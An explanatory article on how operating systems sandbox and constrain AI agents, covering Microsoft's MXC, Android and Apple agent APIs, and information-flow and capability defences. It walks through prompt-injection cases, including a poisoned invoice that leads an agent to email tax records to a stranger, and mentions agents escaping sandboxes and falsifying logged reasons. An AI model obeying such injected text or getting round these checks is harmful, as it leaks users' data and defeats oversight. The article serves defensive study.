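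Coding agents use a filtering proxy, a small program outside the sandbox that makes connections for the programs inside it. The sandbox blocks every route out except the one to the proxy. To reach github.com, a tool gives the proxy that name, and the proxy opens the connection only if the name is on its list of allowed domains. Anthropic's sandbox-runtime, the open-source sandbox that Claude Code uses, supports these lists on the Mac, even though it is built on the same macOS features as Microsoft's sandbox.

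The proxy protects little unless the sandbox blocks other network routes. In early versions of Microsoft's software for Linux and macOS, a program could ignore the proxy and connect directly. According to the notes, by October 2026 a program that ignored the proxy could not connect to anything.

Even then, the proxy usually sees only the name of the site, because the connection is encrypted. If the developer allows github.com, the proxy can't tell the developer's own project from a page where an attacker collects stolen files.

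### Restricting a process on Windows

The Windows equivalent is the AppContainer, a process with its own identity and almost no access until it is granted more. Microsoft first used AppContainers for apps from its store, and in 2023 it previewed a version for traditional desktop programs (*Public Preview : Improve Win32 app security via app isolation*).

In June 2026 Microsoft released a preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a free library that brings the same approach to agents. A developer writes one policy, and MXC translates it into an AppContainer on Windows, Bubblewrap on Linux or Seatbelt on macOS. The default on all three systems is a restricted process, but MXC also offers containers and virtual machines as options.

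Holmwood read the preview's code and describes how MXC starts a command on Windows. MXC first creates an identity for the AppContainer, and Windows attaches the file and network rules to that identity. MXC then prepares the process but keeps it suspended while adding limits on reading the clipboard, sending false keystrokes and touching other programs' windows. A restricted process needs these limits because it still shares the user's desktop, where it might otherwise copy a password from the clipboard. MXC lets the process run only after the limits are in place, so they apply from the agent's first instruction.

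### One policy on three systems

Suppose a developer wants an agent to work on a website. The agent should be able to read and write the project folder, should see no passwords or keys, and should reach only github.com and registry.npmjs.org, where JavaScript programmers publish packages. In simplified form, the policy might look like this:

```
read and write:   ~/projects/site
read only:        system programs and libraries
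deny:             ~/projects/site/.env
network:          github.com, registry.npmjs.org
other variables:  none
```

The third line excludes .env, a file inside the project where web developers often keep passwords. The policy has to exclude it separately because the agent is allowed to read the project folder.

On Linux, Bubblewrap builds a file tree from the system's programs and the project folder, and covers .env with an empty file. It leaves out the developer's real home directory, which holds keys for other servers and logins for cloud services. The new network namespace connects only to the proxy, which allows the two domains on its list.

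On a Mac, the Seatbelt profile denies everything by default, then allows access to the system's programs and the project folder, then denies access to .env. Later rules override earlier ones, so their order matters. The only network connection the profile allows is to the proxy.

On Windows, MXC grants the AppContainer's identity access to the project folder but denies it access to .env. Recent versions of Windows can apply these file rules directly. On older versions, MXC temporarily edits the files' access lists and has to undo the edits afterwards, even if the program crashes. Applying the network rules for the two domains was harder at first. Holmwood found code that created firewall rules for the agent's traffic alone, but Microsoft said in the preview's documentation that filtering by host did not yet work on Windows.

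An agent may be able to use a developer's credentials even when the sandbox hides the files that store them. Programs inherit environment variables from whatever started them, and developers often keep access keys there, so MXC starts the command with a fresh set. Many developers also run a helper program that logs in to servers for them without revealing the key. If the sandbox leaves a connection to that helper open, the agent can log in as the developer without seeing the key.

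GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, uses MXC and lets developers control much of this policy through settings. According to GitHub (2026), each project has lists of folders that the agent may change, may only read or may not open, and switches for the internet, the local network and two kinds of GitHub credentials. With the credentials off, the agent can prepare changes but the developer has to upload them. If the operating system can't enforce the policy, the command fails with an error instead of running unprotected. The sandbox is off by default in the Copilot app.

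MXC's separate lists also allow read-only access, which Tsai found missing from macOS's folder permissions. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, Microsoft's announcement of the general release, gives the example of an agent that needs to read a web server's configuration to understand how a site works. The agent might try to finish its task quickly by changing the configuration, which could break the live site. The policy lets the agent read the file but blocks it from writing to it, regardless of the model's output.

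### A separate account on Windows

Microsoft introduced the agent accounts behind Windows' six-folder setting in October 2025, in *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025). The accounts were for Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that clicks, types and scrolls through apps as a person would.

When the user turns the feature on, Windows creates a standard account for agents, without administrator powers. Windows runs the agent's apps under this account, so its records distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. The agent works in what Microsoft calls an agent workspace, which has its own desktop. The user can keep working, watch the agent's progress or take over. Microsoft also requires these agents to have a trusted signature, which lets it block any that turn out to be malicious.

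The operating system now separates the agent from the user in the same way it has long separated people who share a computer. Because the agent has its own desktop, it also can't see or type into the user's other windows.

MXC has a version of this called session isolation. In the run Holmwood traces, MXC has Windows create a temporary user, shares the folders named in the policy, starts a session, runs the command, ends the session and deletes the user. The temporary user can't reach the original user's settings, saved secrets or login. But the code doesn't show how much else the temporary user can do, because that is controlled by a Windows component Microsoft had not yet released.

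Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) says that the first release of session isolation would support only non-interactive sessions. Such sessions suit long-running background jobs better than agents that have to press buttons in apps.

### Containers and small virtual machines

A container is one or more processes packaged with their own copy of the programs and libraries they need. Engineers build Linux containers mainly from namespaces, with added limits on memory and processor time. Containers are convenient for agents because a developer can install the right tools in one, let the agent change files freely inside it, and delete the container afterwards. But the container's programs still make their system calls to the host's kernel, so a serious bug in that kernel puts the whole machine at risk.

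For this reason, InfoQ's *Windows Platform Security and the Race to Secure AI Agents* cautions that agents in production often need something stronger than a standard container. One option is gVisor, which handles most of a container's system calls itself so that few reach the host's kernel. Another is Kata Containers, which puts each container in a small virtual machine.

Containers on Windows can get a separate kernel because the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL) runs Linux in a virtual machine. A bug in that Linux kernel therefore doesn't directly give an attacker control of Windows. Microsoft made WSL containers generally available at the end of September 2026. Employers can disable them or accept only container images from approved sources, according to *WSL containers are generally available on Windows* (Pogorelec, 2026).

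An attacker who takes over a virtual machine's kernel still has to get through the hypervisor, which offers far fewer ways in than a full operating system. Microsoft's June post cites research showing that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes, and recommends small virtual machines for agents that handle sensitive data or run outside code.

Small virtual machines save time and memory by leaving out parts of the operating system. Hyperlight, another of the systems MXC supports, runs a program with just enough of an operating system to support it, and offers a choice of languages such as Python. That is enough for a script that totals invoices. A coding agent may need a larger virtual machine that can run a compiler, a browser and a database. According to Holmwood, Anthropic runs Claude Cowork, its agent for general computer work, inside a full Linux virtual machine on the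 user's computer, and adds seccomp and a list of allowed domains.

Anthropic's additions make sense because a virtual machine alone doesn't limit what an agent sends out. MXC can use Windows Sandbox, a disposable copy of Windows in a virtual machine. In the June code that Holmwood examined, MXC started the sandbox with networking on. An agent inside it would have had great difficulty reaching the host's other files, but even a strong hypervisor wouldn't have stopped it from uploading the files it had.

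### A separate cloud computer

Windows 365 for Agents runs the agent on a rented Windows computer in Microsoft's data centre. Microsoft's June post described the service as already generally available. The *Windows 365 for Agents documentation* describes computers that organisations can obtain on demand, each with a managed identity. If an attacker takes one over, the organisation can discard it.

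Of the five boundaries, this one protects the user's own machine best, but it is the least convenient because the agent can't use the files and apps on the user's computer unless someone copies or connects them. If an employee connects a work mailbox, an attacker who controls the agent can read the mailbox without compromising the employee's laptop.

### What Microsoft had released by late 2026

Microsoft announced these features over the course of a year, and some were still only planned at the end of it. The agent workspace of October 2025 was an experimental preview. In June 2026, Microsoft said that early versions of process and session isolation would follow shortly. It listed three items as future work: small virtual machines, Linux containers, and a link between MXC and Windows 365 for Agents. Experimental code for some of these was already in the public repository.

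The preview came with a warning from Microsoft that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". Some policies the preview generated gave agents too much access, and on Windows a developer could not yet exclude a folder.

MXC became generally available on 7 October. Microsoft had removed the warning the day before, but according to the notes on MXC, none of the underlying sandboxes changed at the same time. The virtual machines were still experimental, though developers could by then exclude folders on Windows. General availability means that Microsoft will support the software and keep its interface stable, but it isn't evidence that the boundary has become harder to break. The notes recommend MXC as a guardrail against accidents, not as a defence against a determined attacker.

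*Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) lists Codex, Copilot and the popular open-source OpenClaw among the agents that supported MXC in October. Claude Code was due to follow.

### How an employer applies a policy

Microsoft wants organisations to manage all this through three services they may already use. Agent 365 keeps track of an organisation's agents, Entra manages identities, and Intune sends settings to the organisation's computers.

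In the design Microsoft described in June, an administrator uses Agent 365 to find an agent on employees' PCs and sets limits for it, such as which folders it may open. Intune delivers the limits to each PC. When the agent requests a container, Windows checks the request against the employer's policy. Entra gives the agent its own identity, so an investigator can tell whether the employee or the agent deleted a file.

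Most of this was unfinished when MXC came out. Microsoft announced in October that Entra identities for agents on Windows and Agent 365's controls for local agents would arrive "soon", and Millward reports the same about the Intune policies. In November, Microsoft extended agent identity and governance across Entra, its Defender security software and its cloud services, according to InfoQ's *Recap of Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026). This doesn't show whether the Intune policies for containers on an employee's PC had arrived.

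Since October, companies have been able to require the sandbox for GitHub Copilot and set limits that their developers can't weaken (GitHub, 2026). Microsoft's planned Intune policies would cover many agents, but only those whose makers have adopted MXC. Employers who want to control other agents will have to block them or restrict them in some other way.

### How a sandbox goes wrong

A sandbox that works as designed can still protect very little if it is misconfigured, often because of the folders it shares. When MXC's session isolation shares a folder with the agent's account, Windows also shares everything inside that folder. A developer who shared the whole C: drive to avoid errors would remove most of the isolation. Holmwood found an emergency filter in the code that silently drops requests to share entire drives, the Windows folder and a few others. Its programmers noted that the filter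 compares text, so it can miss a folder referred to by another name, and they called for a proper fix in Windows.

Sharing a small folder is also risky if the agent can write to it. Programming tools often run scripts they find in a project, for example each time the programmer saves a version. An agent confined to the project folder could change one of those scripts. The next time the programmer saves a version, the script runs outside the sandbox with all the programmer's access. A careful policy makes those scripts read-only.

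The people who write policies may not know what access a tool needs. MXC has an audit mode that records what a program uses and turns the record into a policy. But MXC switches off the sandbox while it records, so Microsoft tells developers never to use the mode on code they don't trust. The resulting policy also permits everything the program used while being recorded, whether or not it was necessary.

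Isolation also depends on which parts of the agent run inside the sandbox. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes an agent that runs in the user's own session and puts its tool calls in containers. GitHub's sandbox likewise covers the commands and tools that Copilot starts. The agent's runtime stays outside with the user's full access, as does any tool the developer forgot to include. MXC can contain an entire agent, but the agent's developer has to list everything it needs, including its connection to the model.

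Pirch and colleagues tested four agents that people run on their own machines: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. IronClaw's makers put security first, and NemoClaw is Nvidia's attempt to wrap an existing agent in a secure runtime. Several of the agents' protections still failed against an attacker with modest abilities. In all four, the code that decides which files the agent may open had the same privileges as the code that processes incoming messages, so an attacker who took over the message-processing code could defeat the file-access checks. The researchers found that established operating-system techniques could fix many of the flaws, but that running these agents safely takes careful configuration and detailed knowledge, which most people who install an agent to sort their email won't have.

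### When the kernel has a bug

Restricted processes, separate accounts and ordinary containers all depend on the host's kernel, because the kernel enforces their rules. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and each one runs kernel code that handles input from programs. If an agent can reach a serious bug in any of that code, an attacker may gain control of the kernel and bypass its rules about folders and domains.

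An attack surface is the code an attacker can reach, and good sandboxes reduce it. Seccomp reduces it by blocking system calls. On Windows, MXC can turn off the system calls for drawing on screen, which give access to a large, complicated part of the kernel that command-line tools don't need.

Some sandbox features also enlarge the attack surface. Namespaces let ordinary programs use parts of the Linux kernel once reserved for administrators, and attackers have exploited bugs in those parts. Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, now restricts which programs can create namespaces. This prevents some attacks but can also stop an agent's sandbox from starting until someone changes a setting.

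The sandbox's own code can have bugs too. When programmers discussed MXC on the forum Hacker News in October, some distrusted it because it was large and had changed quickly. One said that more lines of MXC had changed in a single month than had changed in two or three years in runc, a standard tool for running containers. Others replied that Bubblewrap and Seatbelt are hard to set up correctly, and that a developer who tried it alone would probably do worse. Both points seem right. A widely used library gives researchers one place to look for mistakes, but an attacker who finds a mistake can use it against every agent that relies on the library.

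## How can an agent operate apps without full control of the screen?

A sandbox can contain an agent that writes code or totals a folder of invoices. Many other jobs depend on apps outside the sandbox, because those apps hold the user's contacts, logins and payment details. Some apps declare structured actions, such as "send a message", which an agent can call directly. With screen automation, the agent instead reads the app's screen and imitates a person's taps and typing. Android has a separate system for each method.

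### A message through AppFunctions

Suppose a user asks an assistant to tell Mary they will be ten minutes late. Android's system for structured actions is AppFunctions, and it works only if the messaging app's developer has prepared for it by declaring a function. In outline, the declaration might look like this:

```
sendMessage
  recipient:  a contact
  text:       the words to send
  returns:    the message as sent
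```

Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* explains that the developer's tools turn such declarations into a file, which Android uses to index the functions on the phone. Each function has a plain-language description. The assistant's model reads these descriptions, chooses a function and fills in the recipient and the text.

The assistant then passes the request to Android, which checks it before the messaging app receives anything. According to utzcoz (2026), an independent developer who read Android's source code, Android first confirms that the caller is the app it claims to be, then consults the employer's policy if there is one. Next, it checks that the caller is on a list of approved agents and has access to this app, and that the function is switched on. If every check passes, Android wakes the messaging app and gives it the request along with the caller's name and signature. The app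 then sends the message using its own code.

Access applies to a pair of apps, the assistant and the app it calls, rather than to a single function. A user who lets an assistant search their messages therefore also lets it send them, unless the messaging app has disabled its sending function or rejects the call. Android can also ship with access already granted for some pairs, but a user's refusal overrides this.

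None of these checks shows the user the message. The assistant or the messaging app can ask "Send this to Mary?", but the sequence utzcoz describes doesn't require either to ask.

Android keeps a record of each call for seven days, including the agent, the app, the time, a link to the conversation, and whether the call came from a user's request or a scheduled task. This is more than was available from macOS in the dispute over Muse. But the record has no field for the function's name or its inputs, so it could show that the assistant used the messaging app at 2.15 without showing that it wrote to Mary. The agent also supplies the reason for the call, so a misbehaving agent could give a false one.

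### The same message through Computer Control

If the messaging app hasn't declared a function, an assistant may be able to use Computer Control, which runs the app in a virtual window in the background. The app's developer doesn't have to change anything. According to Google's *Android Computer Control*, only an assistant that the phone's manufacturer preinstalled can use this feature.

The assistant asks Android for a session and names up to six apps it wants to operate. Android shows the user a prompt, and utzcoz lists the choices as "Allow", "Don't Allow" and "Always Allow". If the user agrees and the phone is unlocked, Android creates a virtual display with its own touchscreen and keyboard. The assistant opens the messaging app there and takes a screenshot. Its model finds the search box, and the assistant taps it, types "Mary" and takes another screenshot to see what happened. It continues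 like this until it taps "Send".

This is slow because, in the code utzcoz read, Android waits two seconds after each tap or text entry, and three after opening an app, before it reports that the screen has settled. If sending the message takes six steps after the app opens, the waiting alone takes 15 seconds. The programmers had marked this timing method as temporary.

Android checks permission when the session starts, and it can stop the assistant from opening apps that the assistant didn't name. It always blocks the assistant from Android's own permission screens, so the assistant can't approve its own requests. Within the messaging app, though, Android has little to check, because it receives a tap as a position on the screen, and a tap on "Send" looks much like a tap on a photo.

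The assistant therefore has to ask for confirmation. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* says that the Gemini assistant "aims to ask" before it sends a communication such as a message to a driver. For passwords, payment details and some other steps, Gemini may pause and have the user take over. But an attacker can target the same assistant that is supposed to ask. The page warns that hidden instructions in an app could trick it into sending messages or placing an order without confirmation.

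Users can also watch what the agent does. While Gemini operates an app, Android shows a notification that the user can't dismiss, and tapping "View progress" shows each action as it happens, according to Google's *Android's Agentic Future*. Google also plans to list which assistants were active in the past 24 hours and which apps they used. Android Authority found a page for this sort of information in an Android 17 beta, but it was still empty. A complete record of screen automation would also have to include the screenshots, and these would be a new store of private data to protect.

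In March 2026, utzcoz examined the code and found no way for employers to set a policy for Computer Control. Employers have since gained some control. Google's *What's new for enterprise in Android 17* describes a block on automation inside work profiles, the separate area of a phone that holds an employer's apps. Administrators can also turn automation off completely on phones they fully manage.

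Neither system is widely available yet. According to Google's documentation, AppFunctions is an experimental feature open to a limited number of apps and agents. Gemini's screen automation works in English with selected apps on the Pixel 10 and Galaxy S26 phones, for adults in the United States and Korea. When Gemini has a direct connection to an app, it uses that instead of screen automation.

### Apple's App Intents

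Apple's structured actions are called App Intents, and its new assistant, Siri AI, uses them to act in other apps on iOS 27 and macOS 27. In *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas*, Apple engineer Niemeyer (2026) demonstrates this with a sample messaging app called UnicornChat. The user asks Siri to message a contact named Glow. Siri matches the name to a contact that the app has described to the system, fills in the recipient and text, and calls the app's sending action. The app sends the message without opening on the screen.

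To allow this, the developer adopts a schema, which is Apple's template for an action and its inputs. Apple's *Messages* lists five messaging schemas: drafting, sending, editing, unsending, and marking messages as read or unread. An app that supports one must support all five, and Apple's programming tools enforce this. Niemeyer explains that Siri needs the drafting action partly for when the user has to confirm a message.

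*Secure your app* (2026), an Apple talk for developers, describes how iOS decides when to ask the user to confirm an action. Each schema has a risk rating based on what the action does; deleting photos, for example, counts as destructive. Before running an action, the system combines this rating with what is happening on the device. If it judges the risk to be high, it asks the user, and if the user declines, the app never runs the action.

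Even an apparently harmless action, such as setting a timer, can be risky. A hidden instruction in an email might get Siri to create a timer whose label contains more instructions. When the user later asks which timers are running, Siri reads the label and the attack continues. Apple gives this as a reason to consider an action's circumstances as well as its type.

The talk also describes a user who wants to message their mother, while an injected instruction changes the recipient to the attacker. With a structured action, the system receives the recipient separately from the message text, so it can show the recipient's name and ask for confirmation before sending. If the system asks and the user pays attention, the user can catch the switch even if the misled model doesn't report its mistake.

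Siri also works from the lock screen, so someone holding a stolen phone might try to use Siri. Developers can require the user to unlock the phone before an action runs. If Apple's schema already sets a requirement, developers can make it stricter but not weaker.

Apple has said less about records of what Siri does. In the Apple forum post *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*, a developer asked whether an app could show users what Siri had done for them and when. An Apple engineer referred the question to another part of the forum. Apple has described a temporary transcript of actions that people take by hand in apps that report them, but its purpose is to help Siri interpret later requests.

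### Actions without a template

Schemas make confirmation easier, but they also restrict what Siri can do. In June 2026, developers in zulfishah's forum thread *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27* complained that Siri could act only through these templates. One noted that the trail, a data type in Apple's own sample hiking app, fitted none of them. The same developer later suggested putting a separate agent inside the app and having Siri send it messages, since messaging did have a template. That might work, but the system would then treat every request as a message and couldn't easily distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones.

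Apple has since relaxed the restriction. Levytam (2026) reports in *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* that a developer preview adds custom actions and multi-step skills. Developers can test them now and submit apps that use them in spring 2027. TWiT's *Apple Unleashes Siri AI for All Apps* (2026) mentions a limit of about 40 actions per app.

Custom actions make risk harder to assess. Apple knows what its own "delete photos" template does, but an app's custom "tidy up" action could rename files or erase them. Apple will need to rely on the developer's description, find another way to judge the action, or ask the user more often.

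Apple also lets apps label what they are showing, so that when a user says "forward the last one", Siri can identify the message they mean. This gives Siri some of the flexibility of screen automation without needing to interpret pixels, while the app still controls what is labeled.

Other companies' assistants have fewer options. The Siri app in iOS 27 lets users switch to ChatGPT, according to Mendes's *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* (2026). MacRumors' *Apple Plans to Let Rival AI Chatbots Integrate With Siri* (2026) reported a broader plan in March, but Apple gave no details of it at its June conference, according to Tom's Guide's *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance*. Being available inside Siri doesn't necessarily let an assistant call other apps' actions. On a Mac, a rival assistant can use screen automation if the user grants the accessibility permission.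 An iPhone app can't control other apps that way, so a rival there depends on the access Apple chooses to provide.

### How Windows registers tools

Windows uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server. For example, a messaging app's server might offer a tool that takes a recipient and text and sends the message. Google describes AppFunctions as the mobile equivalent of MCP tools.

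Users often connect MCP servers by editing each agent's settings, and the operating system treats the servers as ordinary programs. In November 2025, Microsoft previewed a central registry of MCP servers for Windows. A developer declares a server in the app's installation package, and Windows registers it when the user installs the app. An agent can then find the computer's tools in the registry. Microsoft included its own servers for File Explorer and Windows settings.

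Under the security design Microsoft outlined in May 2025, Windows would route requests through a trusted proxy, where it could apply policies and keep records, and users would approve each agent's use of a tool. A user could then decide separately whether to let the agent send the message to Mary. Android doesn't offer that choice because it grants access to a whole app.

The design also required servers to be signed and stopped them from changing a tool's description while running. The model reads these descriptions, so a server could otherwise describe its tool honestly when the user approved it, then add an instruction to copy every message to another address.

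These controls apply only to agents that find their tools through the registry. A developer can still connect an agent directly to an MCP server, which then runs with whatever access the user's account or sandbox allows.

### May an app refuse an agent?

An app can refuse structured actions by declaring none. An Android app can also switch off individual functions, or check a caller's identity and reject the caller. Apple's systems are less flexible for messaging, since a developer who wants Siri to send messages must also let it edit and unsend them.

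Screen automation takes that choice away from the app. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* tells developers that they are "fully in control" with AppFunctions, while the preinstalled assistant is in control with Computer Control. Computer Control needs the user's agreement but not the developer's, though the assistant's maker may exclude some apps.

This departs from the principle, which Google's engineers set out in 2019, that an action on Android needs the consent of the user, the developer and the platform. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, which explains Google's duty to open both features to rivals, makes a similar distinction. It describes structured integration as covering tasks that "the apps and the user" have made available, but for screen automation it mentions only the user's consent.

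An app whose developer objects can still try to detect the agent and block it, as several large Chinese apps did in December 2025.

### The Doubao phone

On 1 December 2025, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released a preview of its Doubao phone assistant on a nubia phone made by ZTE. A user could ask it to compare prices or reply to a message, and it would open and operate the necessary apps.

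ByteDance's Doubao assistant relied on an Android permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which lets a program send taps and keystrokes to other apps. Ordinary apps can't get this permission, but Doubao had it because ByteDance worked with the phone's manufacturer to build the assistant into the system. ByteDance said that the assistant used the permission only after the user authorised it.

Within days, some users found that WeChat had logged them out or wouldn't let them log in. WeChat is China's dominant messaging app and also handles payments. Its owner, Tencent, said it had taken no special action and that the assistant had probably triggered existing security measures. ByteDance disabled the assistant's control of WeChat on 3 December. Users also reported warnings or blocks from the shopping app Taobao, the payment app Alipay and several banks.

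On 5 December, ByteDance said it would restrict the assistant in banking and payment apps and in some games, and stop it from collecting the rewards that apps offer people for spending time in them. ByteDance also called for clear industry rules instead of blanket refusals.

Tencent's explanation is plausible. Malware that takes over a phone can open WeChat and send rapid artificial taps, and so can an assistant working for the phone's owner. A system designed to detect the malware could easily flag both. But the blocks also suited Tencent and Taobao's owner, Alibaba, which compete with ByteDance. Both make AI assistants, and neither would want Doubao to become the way people reach their services. The public evidence doesn't show how much each motive mattered.

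### Whose decision should it be?

App makers have good reason to worry about fraud. A bank may treat a transfer from a customer's usual phone as evidence that the customer made it, and an agent weakens that evidence. The agent may also have read a stranger's instructions. Google warns that an attacker could get an assistant to change a delivery address. It tells users that they are responsible for what Gemini does, including unexpected purchases, but a customer with an unwanted order will probably still complain to the shop.

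App developers may also lose business, because people who open a shopping app see advertisements and recommendations, while an agent can go straight to the item it was told to buy. The European Commission expects apps to benefit from more engagement when assistants can use them. That seems likely for a taxi app that earns money from each ride, but much less likely for an app that earns money from the time people spend looking at it.

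Users can reply that they are asking only for what they could do themselves. People are free to read their own messages and order their own groceries, or to ask a friend to do it, so it is hard to see why software should always be treated differently. For people who can't use a touchscreen, delegation may be the only practical way to use an app. An app that accepts only direct touch would also block the assistive software they rely on.

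Agent makers add that a right to refuse agents would favour companies that already have popular apps. A company could let its own assistant send messages, block rival assistants and call this a security measure. Structured actions alone don't prevent this, because an app can decline to offer them to competitors.

Apps have the strongest reason to refuse an agent when a mistake would have serious consequences or harm someone else, as with a bank transfer or a message sent in the user's name. They have much less reason to refuse when the user only wants to look up their own orders. Apps currently struggle to treat these cases differently under screen automation because they can't reliably tell an approved assistant from a person or from malware, so the easy response is to block the whole account.

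Apps could restrict assistants more narrowly if they could identify them better. Android already gives an app the caller's identity when an assistant uses AppFunctions. If it did the same for screen automation, and confirmed that the phone's owner had approved the assistant, a shopping app could let the assistant fill a basket but require the owner to pay. Much of the mechanism already exists, since Gemini hands control to the user for some payments. However, an app that can identify every assistant could also block only competitors' assistants, and the operating system has no technical way to determine whether it did so for safety or for profit.

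## Why can an agent do harm without breaking any permission?

Suppose the user in the invoice example keeps two folders, Invoices and Tax, inside Documents. The user has allowed the agent to read Documents and send email from the user's account, and now asks it to total the invoices and email the result to an accountant. One invoice contains the attacker's hidden line, which tells the agent to send the tax records to a stranger.

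The agent reads the invoices one by one. When it reaches the poisoned one, the model treats the hidden line as part of the task. The agent opens the tax records, which the operating system allows because they are in Documents. It attaches them to an email to the stranger and connects to the user's mail provider, as it must to email the accountant. It then sends the accountant the correct total, so the user has no reason to suspect anything.

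Each step used access the user had granted, but nobody had approved the combination that caused the harm. *AgenticOS* describes this as "legal capabilities being abused in combination" and gives a workplace example in which an agent is allowed to read an internal company service, summarise what it finds and write a report. An attacker can use those steps together to leak secrets without breaking the rules for any one of them.

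### What the usual checks catch

| Check | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| File permissions | Tax records in a folder the user hasn't granted | Tax records in Documents, which the user granted for the invoices |
| Sandbox | Any file outside the folders it shares with the agent | Misuse of the files inside them |
| Network allowlist | A direct upload to the attacker's server | An email to the attacker through the user's own mail provider |
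| Confirmation prompt | A strange recipient or attachment, if the prompt shows it and the user notices | Details the prompt leaves out, and anything the user approves out of habit |

Even if the sandbox shares only the Invoices folder, the attacker can ask for the invoices instead, and these may contain clients' names, prices and bank details. The agent must read the invoices and send an email to do its job, so least privilege can't remove either permission.

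Allowlists have a similar limit. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) points out that fetching a public web page is normally harmless, unless the requested address contains confidential data. A list of permitted sites has to allow both kinds of request or block both.

Microsoft warned of such an attack when it previewed its agent workspace for Windows. Malicious content in a document or an app's interface could override an agent's instructions and cause "unintended actions like data exfiltration or malware installation", the company said, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Highlights Security Risks Introduced by New Agentic AI Feature*. It advised people to turn the feature on only if they understood the security implications. Understanding them wouldn't protect the tax records, because the feature's folder settings control what an agent can read, not where it sends what it has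 read. Microsoft also wants Windows to be able to verify agents' actions with a tamper-evident log, which might let the user discover the leak afterwards.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s, governs where data can go. The system labels each piece of data and keeps the label on it as programs copy or combine the data.

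Kim and colleagues use two kinds of label. An integrity label records whether the data came from a trusted source, and a confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. When an agent combines several pieces of data, the result is untrusted if any piece was untrusted, and only people who may read every piece may read the result. In the invoice example, the labels might be:

```
                 source       who may read it
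invoices         untrusted    user, accountant
tax records      trusted      user
both combined    untrusted    user
```

The confidentiality rule lets data leave only if every recipient may read it. The stranger isn't on any of the lists of permitted readers, so the system blocks the email to the stranger or asks the user about it.

The integrity rule permits an action only if the model based its decision entirely on trusted sources. This would also block both the stranger's email and the accountant's, because by then the model has read invoices that other people wrote. Kim and colleagues describe a looser policy that requires an action to satisfy only one of the two rules. The accountant's email passes because the accountant is allowed to read the invoices, while the stranger's email fails both rules.

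Once the agent has opened the tax records, everything it writes takes on their stricter label, so the email to the accountant needs approval as well. The attack leaks nothing, but it interrupts the job.

Flowsh applies these rules to the shell, the command line through which agents run other programs. A shell command's effects are hard to predict, so Flowsh runs each command in a sandbox and observes it. A monitor attached to the Linux kernel records which files the command reads, and a proxy handles its network traffic. Flowsh holds the command's file changes in a temporary layer, and if they break a rule, the user accepts or rejects them together at the end. A network request can't be undone, so the proxy blocks a forbidden one before it leaves, and the agent can ask for approval and try again. Flowsh also stores labels with the files, so if the agent saves a summary of the tax records,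 the summary is still labeled private when a new conversation opens it a week later.

Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a loose sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee an action was safe. On 17 office-style tasks, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals per completed task, and its completion rate was 9.7 points lower. In a separate test with no one to approve actions, none of the attacks succeeded, even when the attacker dictated everything the model wrote after the injection.

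These results depend on correct labels. Someone has to mark the tax records as private and decide who may read the invoices, and few people have labelled their files this way.

### Permission for a single operation

Hardy's capabilities, the unforgeable references from the Tymshare story, could provide the task-based permissions that macOS and Windows lack. The system could turn the user's request into a short list of capabilities before the agent reads any invoice:

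```
read    files in Documents/Invoices      until the total is ready
send    the total to the accountant      once
```

The agent can't open the tax records because no capability covers them, and it can't email the stranger because it may send only one email, and only to the accountant.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a system of this kind. A separate model, which sees the user's request but no outside material, writes capabilities that specify the tool, its effect, where each input may come from and how many times the agent may use it. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a particular bill, and a message from another source then tells the agent to use a different account. A filter that checks only the tool and the amount would allow the payment, since neither has changed. ToolFence blocks it because the account number didn't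 come from the bill.

In one set of tests, removing the input checks from the full system raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%.

Withdrawing a capability matters too, because an agent may keep running long after it has finished with a file. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes Portico, a monitor for coding agents. In the main example, an agent needs to edit a second source file for part of a task. Portico issues a temporary capability for that file and cancels it when the tests pass. Portico blocked all ten of the agent's later attempts to reuse cancelled capabilities, while an otherwise identical system that never cancelled them allowed all ten.

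Those were small, controlled tests, and Portico works only if every tool call passes through it and someone has written down what the task requires. Cancelling access also doesn't erase what the agent has already read. If last month's invoices are still in the agent's context, a new injection can get it to repeat them, even though it can no longer open the files.

### Rules over tool calls

On most computers, the owner of a file decides who may use it. Under mandatory access control, an administrator or the system's designer sets rules that ordinary programs can't override, even when they run with the file owner's authority. Android already applies such rules to apps.

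*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) describes a version for agents called SEAgent. It gives each tool fixed labels for attributes such as its sensitivity and whether it returns personal data. During a task, SEAgent keeps a graph of which tools have passed information to the agent. Before each new tool call, it checks the graph against its rules and can allow the call, block it or ask the user.

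One of SEAgent's rules almost fits the invoice example. It blocks the email tool if another tool has returned highly sensitive personal data during the task. But SEAgent labels the tool that reads files, not the files. If the same tool reads invoices and tax records, labeling it "sensitive" stops the agent from emailing the accountant's total, while an ordinary label lets it email the tax records. SEAgent can also check a tool's inputs, so an administrator could get around this with a rule about the folder name.

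*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to draft a new policy for each task from the user's request. For the invoices, the policy might allow the agent to read files in the Invoices folder and send email to the accountant, and nothing else. The model can propose changes as the agent learns more about the job. A solver, a program that reasons in formal logic, then checks whether the new policy would allow any tool call that the old one didn't. If it would, the change needs approval. Otherwise, Progent applies it automatically.

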